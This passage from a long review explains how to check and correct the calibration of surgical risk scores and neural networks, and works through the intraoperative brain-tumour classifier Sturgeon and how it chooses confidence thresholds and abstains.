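| 5% | 700 | 35 | 42 | 6% | 4.5–8% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 60 | 30% | 24–37% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 45% | 36–55% |
| All | 1,000 | 135 | 147 | 14.7% | 13–17% |

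A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, plots stated risk on the horizontal axis and observed rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 5% point is almost on it, the 20% point is 10 percentage points above it and the 60% point is 15 below.

The two large errors affect the patients for whom the predicted risk matters most. If the hospital reserved an intensive care bed for anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, the 200 patients in the middle group would not get one, although 30% of them had the complication. If a surgeon advised against operating when the predicted risk was above 50%, the 100 patients in the top group would get that advice even though their actual risk was about 45%.

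Most models give nearly every patient a different risk, so the evaluator has to sort patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or fit a smooth curve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend the diagram with confidence intervals as the main way to judge calibration. They warn that the diagram's appearance depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, and that patients with very different risks can end up in the same group.

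### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest summary is the ratio of observed to expected events, here 147/135, or 1.09. A ratio above 1 means that the stated risks are too low on average. The calibration intercept measures the same thing on the scale of log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$. It is the value of $a$ that makes this equation fit the results best:

$\text{logit}(P(y=1)) = a + \text{logit}(p)$

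Here $p$ is the stated risk, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A positive intercept means that the risks are too low overall. The calibration slope is the value of $b$ in a second equation, which also lets the spread of the risks change:

$\text{logit}(P(y=1)) = c + b \cdot \text{logit}(p)$

A calibration slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

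The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated risk and the observed rate, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} \lvert \bar{p}_g - \bar{y}_g \rvert$

Group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $N$ patients, with average stated risk $\bar{p}_g$ and observed rate $\bar{y}_g$. In the example, the ECE is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 percentage points.

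The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome:

$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$

| Measure | Perfect value | In the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.13 | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.79 | Risks that are all too high or all too low |
| ECE | 0 | 4.2 points | The direction of the errors, and a large error in a small group |
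| Brier score | 0 | 0.111 | Poor calibration, especially when the outcome is rare |

The 700 low-risk patients outweigh the other 300, which keeps the ECE at an acceptable-sounding 4.2 points. Coarser groups lower it further without any change to the model. Putting the 20% and 60% patients together gives an average stated risk of 33.3% and an observed rate of 35%, and the ECE falls to 1.2 points. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 14.7% would have an ECE of 0 but could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

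Chance can also raise the ECE. In a group of 100 patients whose true risk is 45%, the observed rate will typically differ from 45% by about 4 points, even if the model predicts that risk exactly. Evaluators should therefore not compare ECEs from samples of very different sizes.

The Brier score barely reflects the errors in the example. Replacing each stated risk with the observed rate would lower it only from 0.111 to 0.106. The score also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score had a seemingly excellent Brier score of 0.021, only slightly better than the 0.022 for a model that gives everyone the average risk. *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* reports a seemingly good Brier score of 0.028 and slope of 1.01 for the risk score EuroSCORE II, which predicted about 31 deaths when 44 patients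 died.

Papers also define the intercept in two ways. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) takes the intercept and slope from a single fit (the $c$ and $b$ above) and treats a negative intercept as a sign that the risks are too high overall. In the example, that intercept is −0.20, even though the stated risks are too low overall. An evaluator should fix the slope at 1 when calculating the intercept, or report the ratio of observed to expected events, which is easier to understand.

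Some papers report only the P value of a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks whether predicted and observed event rates differ by more than chance would explain. Van Calster and colleagues call this approach outdated. A badly calibrated model can pass the test in a small sample, and a model with only trivial errors can fail it in a very large one.

### How many cases are enough

The 45 events among 100 patients are compatible with a true rate from 36% to 55%. That is enough to reject the stated 60%, but it leaves a lot of doubt about the right figure. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take about 380 patients in that group. Since only one patient in ten falls into the group, the evaluator would need about 3,800 patients in total.

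Predicted risks of rare complications are much harder to check. If a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 1% and ten of them have the complication, the match looks perfect, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The number of complications matters more than the number of patients. About 100 complications are enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected cases to within roughly 20%. Bile duct injury occurs in 0.3% of operations, so observing 100 cases would take about 33,000 operations, or 67 years at a hospital that does 500 a year. To test such a prediction, hospitals have to pool their cases or test a more common outcome instead.

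A record with no errors is good evidence of a low error rate only if it covers enough cases. *When accuracy hides risk* calculates that an evaluator needs 22 cases without an error to be 90% sure that the error rate is below 10%, 45 for below 5% and 230 for below 1%.

As with conformal prediction, the evaluator should count patients rather than video frames. One way to get a realistic confidence interval is to resample whole patients at random many times and recalculate the measure each time.

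A small sample can still reveal a large error. In *Performance of predictive scores for in-hospital mortality in surgical infective endocarditis*, 21 of 70 patients died after surgery for infected heart valves. Three risk scores all predicted far too few deaths, with calibration intercepts from 1.14 to 1.75, but the sample was too small to tell which score ranked patients best.

### Good rankings and wrong risks at new hospitals

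The Bogotá study shows how badly a widely used score can fail in a new place. EuroSCORE II predicts death in hospital from 18 facts about the patient and the operation, and an older version adds up points. These scores and the STS score are not neural networks, but the same test would apply to a network.

| Score | Operations | AUC | Average predicted risk | Deaths observed | Slope | Brier score |
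|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II | 1,486 | 0.736 | 3.1% | 7.9% | 1.04 | 0.070 |
| Additive EuroSCORE | 1,486 | 0.733 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 1.94 | 0.070 |
| STS | 1,076 | 0.815 | 2.3% | 6.1% | 1.31 | 0.055 |

The STS score ranked patients best but had the largest proportional error, with 2.7 times as many deaths as it predicted. The two EuroSCORE versions had the same Brier score, although one understated deaths by a factor of 2.5 and the other by 1.5. EuroSCORE II's nearly perfect slope means its predicted risks had about the right spread but were all too low.

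Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues could not determine why more patients died than EuroSCORE II predicted. Possible causes include the hospital's altitude of 2,600 metres, the high share of urgent or emergency operations (82.3%), and any differences between local care and care where the scores' developers got their data. When the team changed how they handled missing data and definitions, observed deaths were still between 2.37 and 3.05 times the predicted number.

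A hospital-wide figure can also hide larger errors among some patients. *Early Mortality in Reoperative Cardiac Surgery* reports that EuroSCORE II had an AUC of 0.80 in patients having repeat heart surgery, but 1.46 times as many patients died as it predicted. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10–20%, deaths were 2.06 times the predicted number. The evaluator should redraw the diagram for each major type of operation, level of urgency and group of patients. In Bogotá, 12.8% of women died compared with 5.8% of men, which is a good reason to check the sexes separately.

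Developers with data from several hospitals can test for this before release. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* trained on data from two of three hospitals and tested on the third, leaving out each hospital in turn. Developers should report each hospital's calibration separately, because an average over the three tests would hide a single bad result.

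A more complex model is not necessarily better calibrated. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* compared EuroSCORE II with newly trained models, including a neural network, on British data. The best new models ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.834 against 0.817, but calibration did not improve significantly.

### Calibration that drifts over time

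A model can also become inaccurate at the hospital where it once worked. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes this happening to the original EuroSCORE in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the score predicted an average 5.6% risk of death, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The predicted death rate had gone from about a third above the actual rate to nearly three times it. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, EuroSCORE's developers responded in 2012 with EuroSCORE II, which used data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. This is the version that predicted too few deaths in Bogotá.

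The same paper on validation describes models, some of them neural networks, that were trained to predict kidney injury using 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals. Over the next nine years, the models increasingly overstated the risk as kidney injury became less common. Their AUCs stayed at about 0.75, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would not have noticed.

The opposite can happen too. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five models on British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on 69,891 operations from 2017 to early 2019. The neural network began the test period with the best calibration, but logistic regression had overtaken it by the end. Still, the trend line for the network's monthly ECE rose by only about 0.14 percentage points over 27 months. The trend line for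 its AUC fell more noticeably, from about 0.83 to 0.79, the fastest decline of any model in the study.

The network's ECE was about 1 point in a typical month but only 0.3 points over the whole period. This is probably because a month has only about 2,600 operations, so chance creates larger gaps. An evaluator looking for drift should compare periods with similar numbers of events.

### Networks that read surgical video

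The largest comparison of calibration in surgical video comes from a competition described in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen teams trained networks on 700 gallbladder videos and submitted the networks for testing on another 300. For each frame, a network estimated the probability that the surgeon had met each of the three criteria for the critical view of safety, such as clearing the fat around the duct and artery.

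The team Farm ranked first for accuracy but ninth for calibration, while Transformers ranked eleventh for accuracy and fifth for calibration. Across the teams, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy correlated much more closely with robustness to different cameras, countries and techniques, at 0.96.

However, the organisers measured calibration in an unusual way, by comparing each probability with a target based on three surgeons' answers and how confident each surgeon was. A yes from a surgeon with confidence $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, counted as $(1+c)/2$ and a no as $(1-c)/2$. The target was the average of the three values.

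The surgeons' average confidence on the test videos was 0.58. If three surgeons with that confidence all answered no, the target would be 21%, not 0%. A network that output 1% for the same frame would agree with all three surgeons but receive a penalty of 0.04, nearly twice the winning team's average of 0.022.

The competition therefore measured how well the networks reproduced surgeons' doubts. That may be useful, but it does not show whether frames marked 90% met the criterion 90% of the time. Farm's probabilities tended to be below the targets, as one would expect if the network correctly gave low probabilities to frames that did not meet the criterion. A hospital considering one of these networks would need an ordinary reliability diagram, and should not compare these Brier scores with those from studies that use yes-or-no outcomes.

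### Most studies leave calibration out

No recent review counts calibration reports across all surgical AI, but reviews of particular operations and outcomes suggest they are uncommon. Botoncea, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, found that 9 of 59 publications (15.3%) reported calibration. Only four of the publications that developed a model tested it in a different place. These figures are weak evidence about neural networks, because 45 of the 59 publications were about point scores and only four were about machine learning. A point score's calibration can be checked only if its developers attach probabilities to the scores.

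Reviews focused on machine learning found much the same. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction*, on mouth cancer, reports that studies almost never assessed calibration. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* criticises studies for reporting a favourable AUC without calibration. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a review of 12 studies of a spinal cord condition, found that calibration and sample size planning were among the items studies most often left out.

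Even large studies can omit calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* lists a French study of 165,640 heart surgery patients that tested a transformer, a type of neural network, and reported its AUC but not its calibration. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* covers 19 prospective studies, including eight randomised trials, and none of the 19 fully met the reporting standard for prediction models. A hospital should therefore expect to ask the developer for a reliability diagram, or to draw its own.

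### Recalibrating at a new site

If a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, the hospital can often correct the predictions without retraining the model. The simplest correction adds the calibration intercept to every patient's predicted log-odds. EuroSCORE II's intercept in Bogotá was 1.03, so this correction would multiply the predicted odds of death by 2.8, raising a predicted risk of 2% to 5.4% and one of 10% to 24%.

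Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, corrects both the level and the spread using $c$ and $b$ from the second equation above. Temperature scaling, described in the previous section, changes only the spread. For a yes-or-no network, it moves all risks towards 50% or all away from it, so it cannot raise risks on both sides of 50% at once.

Logistic recalibration can leave large errors. In the example with 1,000 patients, it would change the stated risks of 5%, 20% and 60% to about 7%, 21% and 53%. The observed rates were 6%, 30% and 45%, so the estimate for the middle group would barely improve. A more flexible curve could fit all three groups, but it would need more data to avoid fitting chance variation.

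About 100 events are enough for a rough correction of the level, but correcting the slope takes many more. The 95% interval for EuroSCORE II's slope was about ±0.34 with 44 deaths in the bypass study and ±0.22 with 117 deaths in Bogotá. At that rate, narrowing it to ±0.1 would take roughly 570 deaths, or about 35 years of heart surgery at the Bogotá hospital. A hospital with few events should probably correct only the level, unless the slope is clearly wrong.

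The evaluator then needs to test the corrected model on new patients. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues updated EuroSCORE II on operations from 2019 to 2021 and tested it on operations from 2022 to 2026. They compared three types of update, which were a change of intercept, logistic recalibration, and a full re-estimate of the weight given to each fact about the patient.

Recalibration sometimes makes no visible difference. In *SURGE-ahead postoperative delirium prediction*, a model that predicts confusion after surgery had an AUC of 0.86 at a new site, and its Brier score was 0.14 both before and after recalibration on local patients. The model already seemed well calibrated, but the Brier score alone is not sensitive enough to confirm this.

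Recalibration cannot repair poor discrimination, because patients with the same original risk estimate all get the same corrected one. If a model gives a robust patient and a frail patient the same 20% risk, no formula applied to that 20% can separate them. The usual corrections keep patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. If a model ranks patients no better than chance, the best correction gives everyone the average risk, which is well calibrated but doesn't help clinicians decide whom to treat differently.

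Correcting a score without knowing why it was wrong can also be dangerous. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues recommend local recalibration before anyone uses the scores to counsel patients or compare hospitals. This makes sense for counselling, since patients need to know the risk at the hospital treating them. But a score adjusted to match a hospital's own death rate cannot show whether that rate is too high, so the hospital should keep the original predictions for comparing its results with those of other hospitals.

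### When the right answer is in dispute

All these calculations treat the reference standard as correct, which is reasonable for deaths but less so for a panel's opinion. Suppose 4 of 20 qualified surgeons would say that a video shows the critical view of safety. If researchers pick three of the 20 at random and take the majority vote, the chance of a yes is 8.8%. A network that states 20% for many such videos would match the share of surgeons exactly, but the diagram would show an observed rate of about 9%. If all 20 surgeons voted on every video, the majority would always say no and the observed rate would be zero. The network would then seem worse calibrated, although it and the videos were the same.

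*When accuracy hides risk* shows how this affects a safety check whose threshold allows false confirmations in about 10% of inadequate videos. The system wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 inadequate test videos (10.5%), close to the intended rate. But the rate was 21% (8 of 39) when one of the three surgeons had judged the view adequate, compared with 8.5% when all three had judged it inadequate. Because only 39 videos were disputed, the 21% has a wide interval, from 9% to 37%.

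The researchers argue that better networks can make this worse. A more accurate network gives higher scores to videos that more surgeons would approve, so its false confirmations are more likely to be in disputed cases. They prove this for a simplified model of how panels vote. The evidence from real networks is weaker, because the less accurate of the two they tested wrongly confirmed more disputed videos (12 of 39).

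A stricter threshold, chosen to limit false confirmations among disputed videos as well, cut them from 8 to 2 in that group, but it also cut the share of adequate views that the system confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. Whether this trade is sensible depends partly on who was right about the disputed videos, and three votes per video are too few to tell. The researchers estimate with a statistical model that most surgeons would reject 77% of these videos, but without the model's assumptions the figure could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

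An evaluator who relies on expert labels should keep every surgeon's vote and draw separate diagrams for unanimous and disputed cases. Having a larger panel label a sample of the disputed cases would help show how often the majority vote of three surgeons matches what most surgeons think.

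## Deciding when the confidence is high enough to act

A confidence of 90% may be high enough for reserving an intensive care bed but far too low for drilling next to an artery. The right threshold depends on the benefit of acting on a correct output and the harm of acting on a wrong one, so a hospital needs a separate threshold for each action.

Let $p$ be the probability that the output is right. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a right output and $H$ the harm of acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting. On average, acting does more good than harm if

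$pB > (1-p)H$

which rearranges to

$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$

The threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, 75% if the harm is 3 times the benefit, and 95% if it is 19 times the benefit. Only the ratio matters, so surgeons can ask how many successes would make up for one failure, without having to put an absolute value on a stroke.

### Is 75% enough to drill beside the carotid?

One neurosurgeon in the display survey asked whether 75% certainty was enough to drill next to the carotid artery. Suppose the 75% is an accurate probability that the bone to be drilled is clear of the artery. Drilling safely gives access to a little more tumour, but injuring the artery could kill the patient. If surgeons judge the injury to be 99 times as bad as the extra access is good, the threshold for drilling is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. Drilling at 75% in 100 such cases would, on average, bring 75 gains of one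 unit and 25 losses of 99 units, a net loss of 2,400 units. A 75% probability would be enough only if the injury were less than three times as bad as the access is good.

A threshold of 99% is also hard to verify, because it takes the 230 or so error-free cases mentioned in the previous section.

The same ratio gives a much lower threshold for a warning. If drilling requires 99% certainty that the bone is clear, the system should warn the surgeon whenever the probability of an artery exceeds 1%. A 50% probability threshold for colouring a pixel as artery on an overlay is far too high for a warning.

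The surgeon can also check with an ultrasound probe. Suppose a check always settles the question, and its time and trouble count as 0.05 units of harm. Checking is then better than drilling straight away if 0.05 is less than the expected harm of drilling, $(1-p)H$, which here is true when the certainty is below about 99.95%. Checking is also better than giving up on the extra tumour when the certainty is above 5%, so at a reading of 75% checking is the best of the three options.

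### Net benefit and decision curves

To judge a network over many patients, an evaluator can count its successes and subtract its failures, weighted by the same ratio of harm to benefit. The result is called net benefit:

$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$

Here $t$ is the threshold and $N$ is the number of patients. $TP$ is the number of patients above the threshold who had the event, and $FP$ is the number above it who did not. Because $t = H/(H+B)$, the weight $t/(1-t)$ equals $H/B$.

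The network in the previous section predicted a risk of 5%, 20% or 60% for each of 1,000 patients, and the observed rates in those groups were 6%, 30% and 45%. The table shows the network's net benefit per 1,000 patients at three thresholds.

| Policy | Threshold 10% | Threshold 25% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the network's stated risks | 83 | 27 | −10 |
| Follow the risks after correcting them to the observed rates | 83 | 40 | 0 |
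| Act on every patient | 52 | −137 | −706 |
| Act on no patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 25%, the earlier threshold for reserving an intensive care bed, only the 100 patients with a stated risk of 60% qualify. Of these, 45 had the complication and 55 did not. Each unnecessary bed counts a third as much as a necessary one, so the net benefit is 45 − 55/3, or 27. If the risks are corrected, the 200 patients in the middle group also qualify, and the net benefit rises to 40. At a threshold of 50%, the hospital would do better to ignore the uncorrected network. The correction does not change the AUC, so these differences in net benefit would not show up in it.

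A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, next to the lines for acting on everyone and on no one. Surgeons or patients who disagree about the ratio of harm to benefit can each look at their own threshold. But net benefit assumes that acting helps every patient who would have had the event, and by the same amount. When the decision is whether to operate, the evidence on treatment effects described earlier has to support that assumption.

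### Answer rate and errors among the answers

A system can also abstain, deferring to the clinician when its confidence is below the threshold. A report of its performance then has to give both the share of cases it answers and the share of those answers that are wrong, because either figure alone can mislead. For example, a system that answered only the easiest 1% of cases might never be wrong, but it would rarely help the clinician.

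Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is at least 95%. If its confidence values are well calibrated, a case that scores exactly 95% has a 5% chance of being wrong. The average error rate among the answered cases will be lower than 5%, because most of them may score 99% or more. A surgeon whose patient only just passes the threshold should not rely on that average, because it understates the risk of error for that patient.

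### Why the type of brain tumour matters

Sturgeon, a network that classifies brain tumours during surgery, is a practical example of a confidence threshold. Surgeons want to remove as much tumour as they can without damaging the brain, and how much risk is worth taking depends partly on the type of tumour. Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*. Doctors consider diffuse midline gliomas with a particular histone mutation incurable, so the surgeon should mainly take tissue for diagnosis and protect the patient's quality of life. Removing the last remnant of a medulloblastoma adds little to survival. If the tumour is an atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour, an aggressive childhood cancer, the surgeon should try to remove all of it.

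Surgeons often don't know the tumour's type when they start operating. Scans can be inconclusive, and so can a frozen section, in which a pathologist examines a quickly frozen slice of tumour under a microscope. The final diagnosis sometimes differs from the frozen-section result. Some patients then need a second operation, while others have had more tissue removed than necessary.

The benefit of removing more tumour is uncertain. Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues (2026) point out in *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy* that the evidence on medulloblastoma is retrospective. The commonly used limit of 1.5 cm² of remaining tumour is almost impossible to judge during surgery. A surgeon could therefore still be unsure how much to remove even when a network names the medulloblastoma subtype with 99% confidence.

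### How Sturgeon reaches an answer

Sturgeon uses DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that differs between tumour types. The standard laboratory test reads about 450,000 sites but takes several days. Nanopore sequencing, which reads DNA strands as they pass through tiny pores, produces data immediately, but in the time available during surgery it covers only 0.5–4% of those sites, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

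There were too few nanopore samples to train a network, so Vermeulen and colleagues simulated them. They started with 2,801 profiles from the standard test, kept a small random part of each and flipped 10% of the readings they kept to imitate errors. This produced 36.8 million training examples covering 91 classes of tumour and normal tissue. They trained four networks on different parts of the data, and Sturgeon uses the result from whichever network is most confident.

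Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. This is an excellent result, but the team measured it on simulated runs, testing each of the four networks separately on profiles it had not trained on. Picking the most confident of the four tends to raise the stated confidence, so the combined system needs its own check on real samples. The team used one temperature per network at all sequencing depths, which could leave calibration errors in the sparsest runs.

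The team chose a threshold of 0.95 to be conservative, rather than deriving it from harms and benefits. That threshold is right if the harm of acting on a wrong diagnosis is 19 times the benefit of acting on a right one. The ratio probably differs between tumours. Mistaking an AT/RT for an incurable glioma could lead the surgeon to leave tumour that should have been removed, while the opposite mistake could injure a child for no gain.

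### Eighteen answers and seven abstentions

Vermeulen and colleagues ran Sturgeon during 25 operations, 20 on children in Utrecht and five on adults in Amsterdam. Surgeons took a piece of tumour about 5 mm across and divided it between the pathologist and the sequencing laboratory. The result took less than 90 minutes.

Sturgeon gave the correct diagnosis in 18 operations (72%) and abstained in seven. Four of the seven samples contained too little tumour and too much normal tissue. One tumour belonged to a class missing from the training data, and the team described the other two as exotic cases. After the fourth operation, the laboratory began extracting DNA from up to three parts of each sample where possible. Meanwhile, the pathologist checked which part contained the most tumour and phoned the laboratory to tell them which to use.

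An abstention rate of 28% may not result from sparse data alone. The team also collected profiles of 94 children's brain tumours from the standard test, which reads far more sites, and 26 of them (also 28%) still scored below the recommended threshold of the established Heidelberg classifier.

Sturgeon made no errors in 18 answers, which is encouraging, but 18 answers are too few to tell us much about rare errors. If the true error rate were 15%, Sturgeon would still get 18 in a row right about 5% of the time ($0.85^{18} = 0.054$), so the results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%, the team would need 59 answers without an error. That would take about 82 operations if Sturgeon kept giving answers in the same share of cases.

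The 25 operations also can't show whether Sturgeon improved surgery, because surgeons received its results during only two. In both, the frozen section had already suggested ependymoma, and Sturgeon's result was consistent with that and added the subtype.

### What the threshold costs

Vermeulen and colleagues also tested Sturgeon on 415 sequencing runs from another group's public data, enough to show the benefits and drawbacks of the threshold.

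| Threshold | Runs answered | Right | Wrong | Answer rate | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 415 | 383 | 32 | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 260 | 252 | 8 | 63% | 3.1% |

The threshold removed 24 wrong answers but also 131 right ones. If a right answer that the surgeon never sees has no value, this trade makes sense only when a wrong answer does at least 5.5 times as much harm as a right one does good (131/24). At the ratio of 19 implied by the threshold, answering every run would lose 225 units (383 − 19 × 32), while abstaining below 0.95 gains 100.

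The 3.1% error rate is less certain than it looks, because the 415 runs came from 382 samples and four of the eight confident errors came from a single sample. Counting that sample once would lower the error rate to about 2%. The repeated error also suggests that running the same tumour again may only produce the same wrong answer.

### Confusion between related tumours

Sturgeon's accuracy varies between classes. In the simulated test set, 80 of the 91 classes had a true positive rate above 0.95 at the 0.95 threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, 26 classes had a rate below 0.8. These rates must exclude cases where the network abstained, because otherwise lowering the threshold could only raise them. The network performed worst on closely related tumours, such as subtypes of glioblastoma or of hormone-producing pituitary tumours. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into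 a number from 0 to 1, was 0.935 for exact classes and 0.984 for broader families.

An error within a family can still change the operation. The team simulated 500 runs from each of 68 children's tumours that the Heidelberg classifier had clearly identified. At one stage of sequencing, Sturgeon gave a confident wrong answer in 155 of the 34,000 runs, and 141 of those came from two tumours. It misclassified one, a type of glioblastoma, as the class with the histone mutation, and a surgeon who relied on that result might stop early. The other was a group 4 medulloblastoma that Sturgeon sometimes placed in group 3. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues consider group 4 the subgroup in which a confirmed diagnosis is most likely to favour removing as much tumour as possible, so this error could also lead a surgeon to leave tumour behind.

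The average error rate of 0.5% therefore hides a rate of about 14% for those two patients.

Some abstentions are unnecessary because the leading diagnoses call for the same operation. Suppose Sturgeon gives 60% to one glioblastoma subtype and 36% to another, and the surgeon would remove as much as possible of either. Neither score passes the 95% threshold, but together they reach 96%, which is enough for the decision. Sturgeon already adds scores this way for two similar medulloblastoma classes and for two pilocytic astrocytoma classes.

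Brändl, Steiger and colleagues went further in *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data* (2025), merging the same 91 classes into 44 by clinical importance. This raised their classifier's accuracy on simulated samples from 94.5% to 97.7%. But merging can discard useful information. They combined six glioblastoma subtypes, although Vermeulen and colleagues cite a report that complete removal prolongs survival in two subtypes but not in a third. A hospital should merge classes only if its surgeons would treat them the same way.

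### Adding a pathologist's opinion

Vermeulen and colleagues expect a pathologist to combine Sturgeon's result with the frozen section, the patient's history and the tumour's location. They suggest that a score below 0.95 could then be enough to act on. This is reasonable, because the threshold should apply to the final diagnosis, and Sturgeon's score is only part of the evidence for it.

Suppose Sturgeon gives 85% to ependymoma and 15% to medulloblastoma, and the pathologist thinks the tissue's appearance is six times as likely with ependymoma as with medulloblastoma. Multiplying the odds of 85 to 15 by six gives 34 to 1, or a 97% probability of ependymoma, so the combined diagnosis passes the threshold. If the appearance were six times as likely with medulloblastoma instead, the probability of ependymoma would drop to 49%.

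This calculation assumes that the two sources err independently. Both receive parts of the same sample, so if the surgeon has cut out mostly normal tissue, both may fail. The pathologist should also form an opinion before seeing Sturgeon's answer, or they may just repeat it.

In simulated runs from the 68 clearly identified tumours, with no pathologist involved, a confidence threshold of 0.8 gave 95.3% right answers and 2.0% wrong ones after about 25 minutes of sequencing. A threshold of 0.95 gave 86.2% right and 0.5% wrong. Lowering the threshold therefore added about six right answers for each extra wrong one. If a pathologist could catch even half of those extra errors, the lower threshold would be much more attractive, but that would need testing in real operations.

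### Sturgeon in routine use

The Princess Máxima Center, a children's cancer hospital in Utrecht, developed Sturgeon with UMC Utrecht, the city's university hospital, and now uses it routinely. According to UMC Utrecht, the centre judged the results reliable enough to use for children whose tumour type might decide the surgical strategy. In *Ultra fast deep learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*, the neuropathologist Pieter Wesseling describes more than 50 operations. Sturgeon was right in the vast majority, and almost all the other results fell below the confidence threshold, though a few may have been confident errors or failed runs.

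Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues described the centre's later evaluation of what surgeons did with the result in *How ‘Sturgeon’ guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology*. They found that the result supported the planned approach in most cases and led to a meaningful change in others. Using Sturgeon was associated with fewer repeat operations, and families got results earlier. The molecular biologist Lennart Kester, in *Real-time nanopore methylation and genomic profiling for pediatric cancer*, says that the diagnoses reduced the need for second operations. His claim is stronger than the association supports, since other advances, such as MRI scanning during surgery, could have had the same effect. Fewer repeat operations would also not be worth having if surgeons achieved them by causing more damage the first time.

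Based on early studies from several groups, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues estimate that such a diagnosis changes the strategy in roughly 10–20% of operations. An older paper, *Intraoperative DNA methylation classification of brain tumors impacts neurosurgical strategy* (2021), reports a much higher figure for a similar method, which would have supported a change in 12 of 20 patients. That figure counts changes the result would have justified, not changes surgeons actually made. A better study would record the surgeon's plan before the result arrives and compare it with the operation performed, as Eelkman Rooda and colleagues propose. They worry that hospitals are adopting the technology faster than researchers are producing strong evidence, and that a controlled trial may become impossible once doctors regard the technology as standard.

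### Faster rivals and different thresholds

Brändl and colleagues argue that a diagnosis can realistically affect how much tumour a surgeon removes only if it arrives within an hour of the surgeon reaching the tumour. Sturgeon often takes longer. Their program, MethyLYZR, gave accurate results after 15 minutes of sequencing, plus about 22 minutes to extract the DNA. They tested it on more than 200 samples, but sequenced only ten next to the operating room. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues find that Sturgeon's result arrives in time if the surgeon sends tissue as soon as the tumour is exposed, because the difficult decisions usually come near the end of the removal.

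MethyLYZR uses naive Bayes rather than a neural network. It starts with a probability for each tumour class and updates it as each methylation reading arrives. Basic naive Bayes treats the readings as independent, but many are correlated, so it would count nearly the same evidence several times and push the probabilities towards 0% or 100%. MethyLYZR weights the readings partly to offset this. A hospital should check MethyLYZR's calibration before assuming that its 95% means the same as Sturgeon's.

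Thresholds generally do not transfer well between classifiers. The Heidelberg classifier's recommended threshold for diagnosis is 0.84, and *Rapid DNA methylation-based classification of pediatric brain tumors from ultrasonic aspirate specimens* set separate thresholds for nanopore data. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* lists calibration among the remaining problems for nanopore methods, along with variable DNA quality and sequencing yield.

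Rapid-CNS2, another nanopore system, provides a tumour class within 30 minutes during surgery and a full molecular profile within 24 hours. *Prospective, multicenter validation of a platform for rapid molecular profiling* (2025) reports tests on 301 samples, 18 of them sequenced during operations. The same team's MNP-Flex classifier was 99.2% accurate on exact classes across more than 78,000 samples. That accuracy applies with score thresholds in place, so a fair comparison with Sturgeon also requires knowing what share of samples passed them.

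An even faster option is stimulated Raman histology, which uses laser light to produce a microscope image without staining. *Artificial intelligence innovations in neurosurgical oncology* describes a neural network that reads these images and gives a diagnosis in under three minutes. According to Brändl and colleagues, such networks distinguish only 13 classes, while molecular methods distinguish more than 100. Thirteen could be enough when the surgeon only needs to know the broad type of tumour.

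### What the surgeon does when the system abstains

Surgeons rarely stop operating to wait for a result. They keep removing the parts they would take out whatever the diagnosis, which gives the laboratory time to respond if the network abstains.

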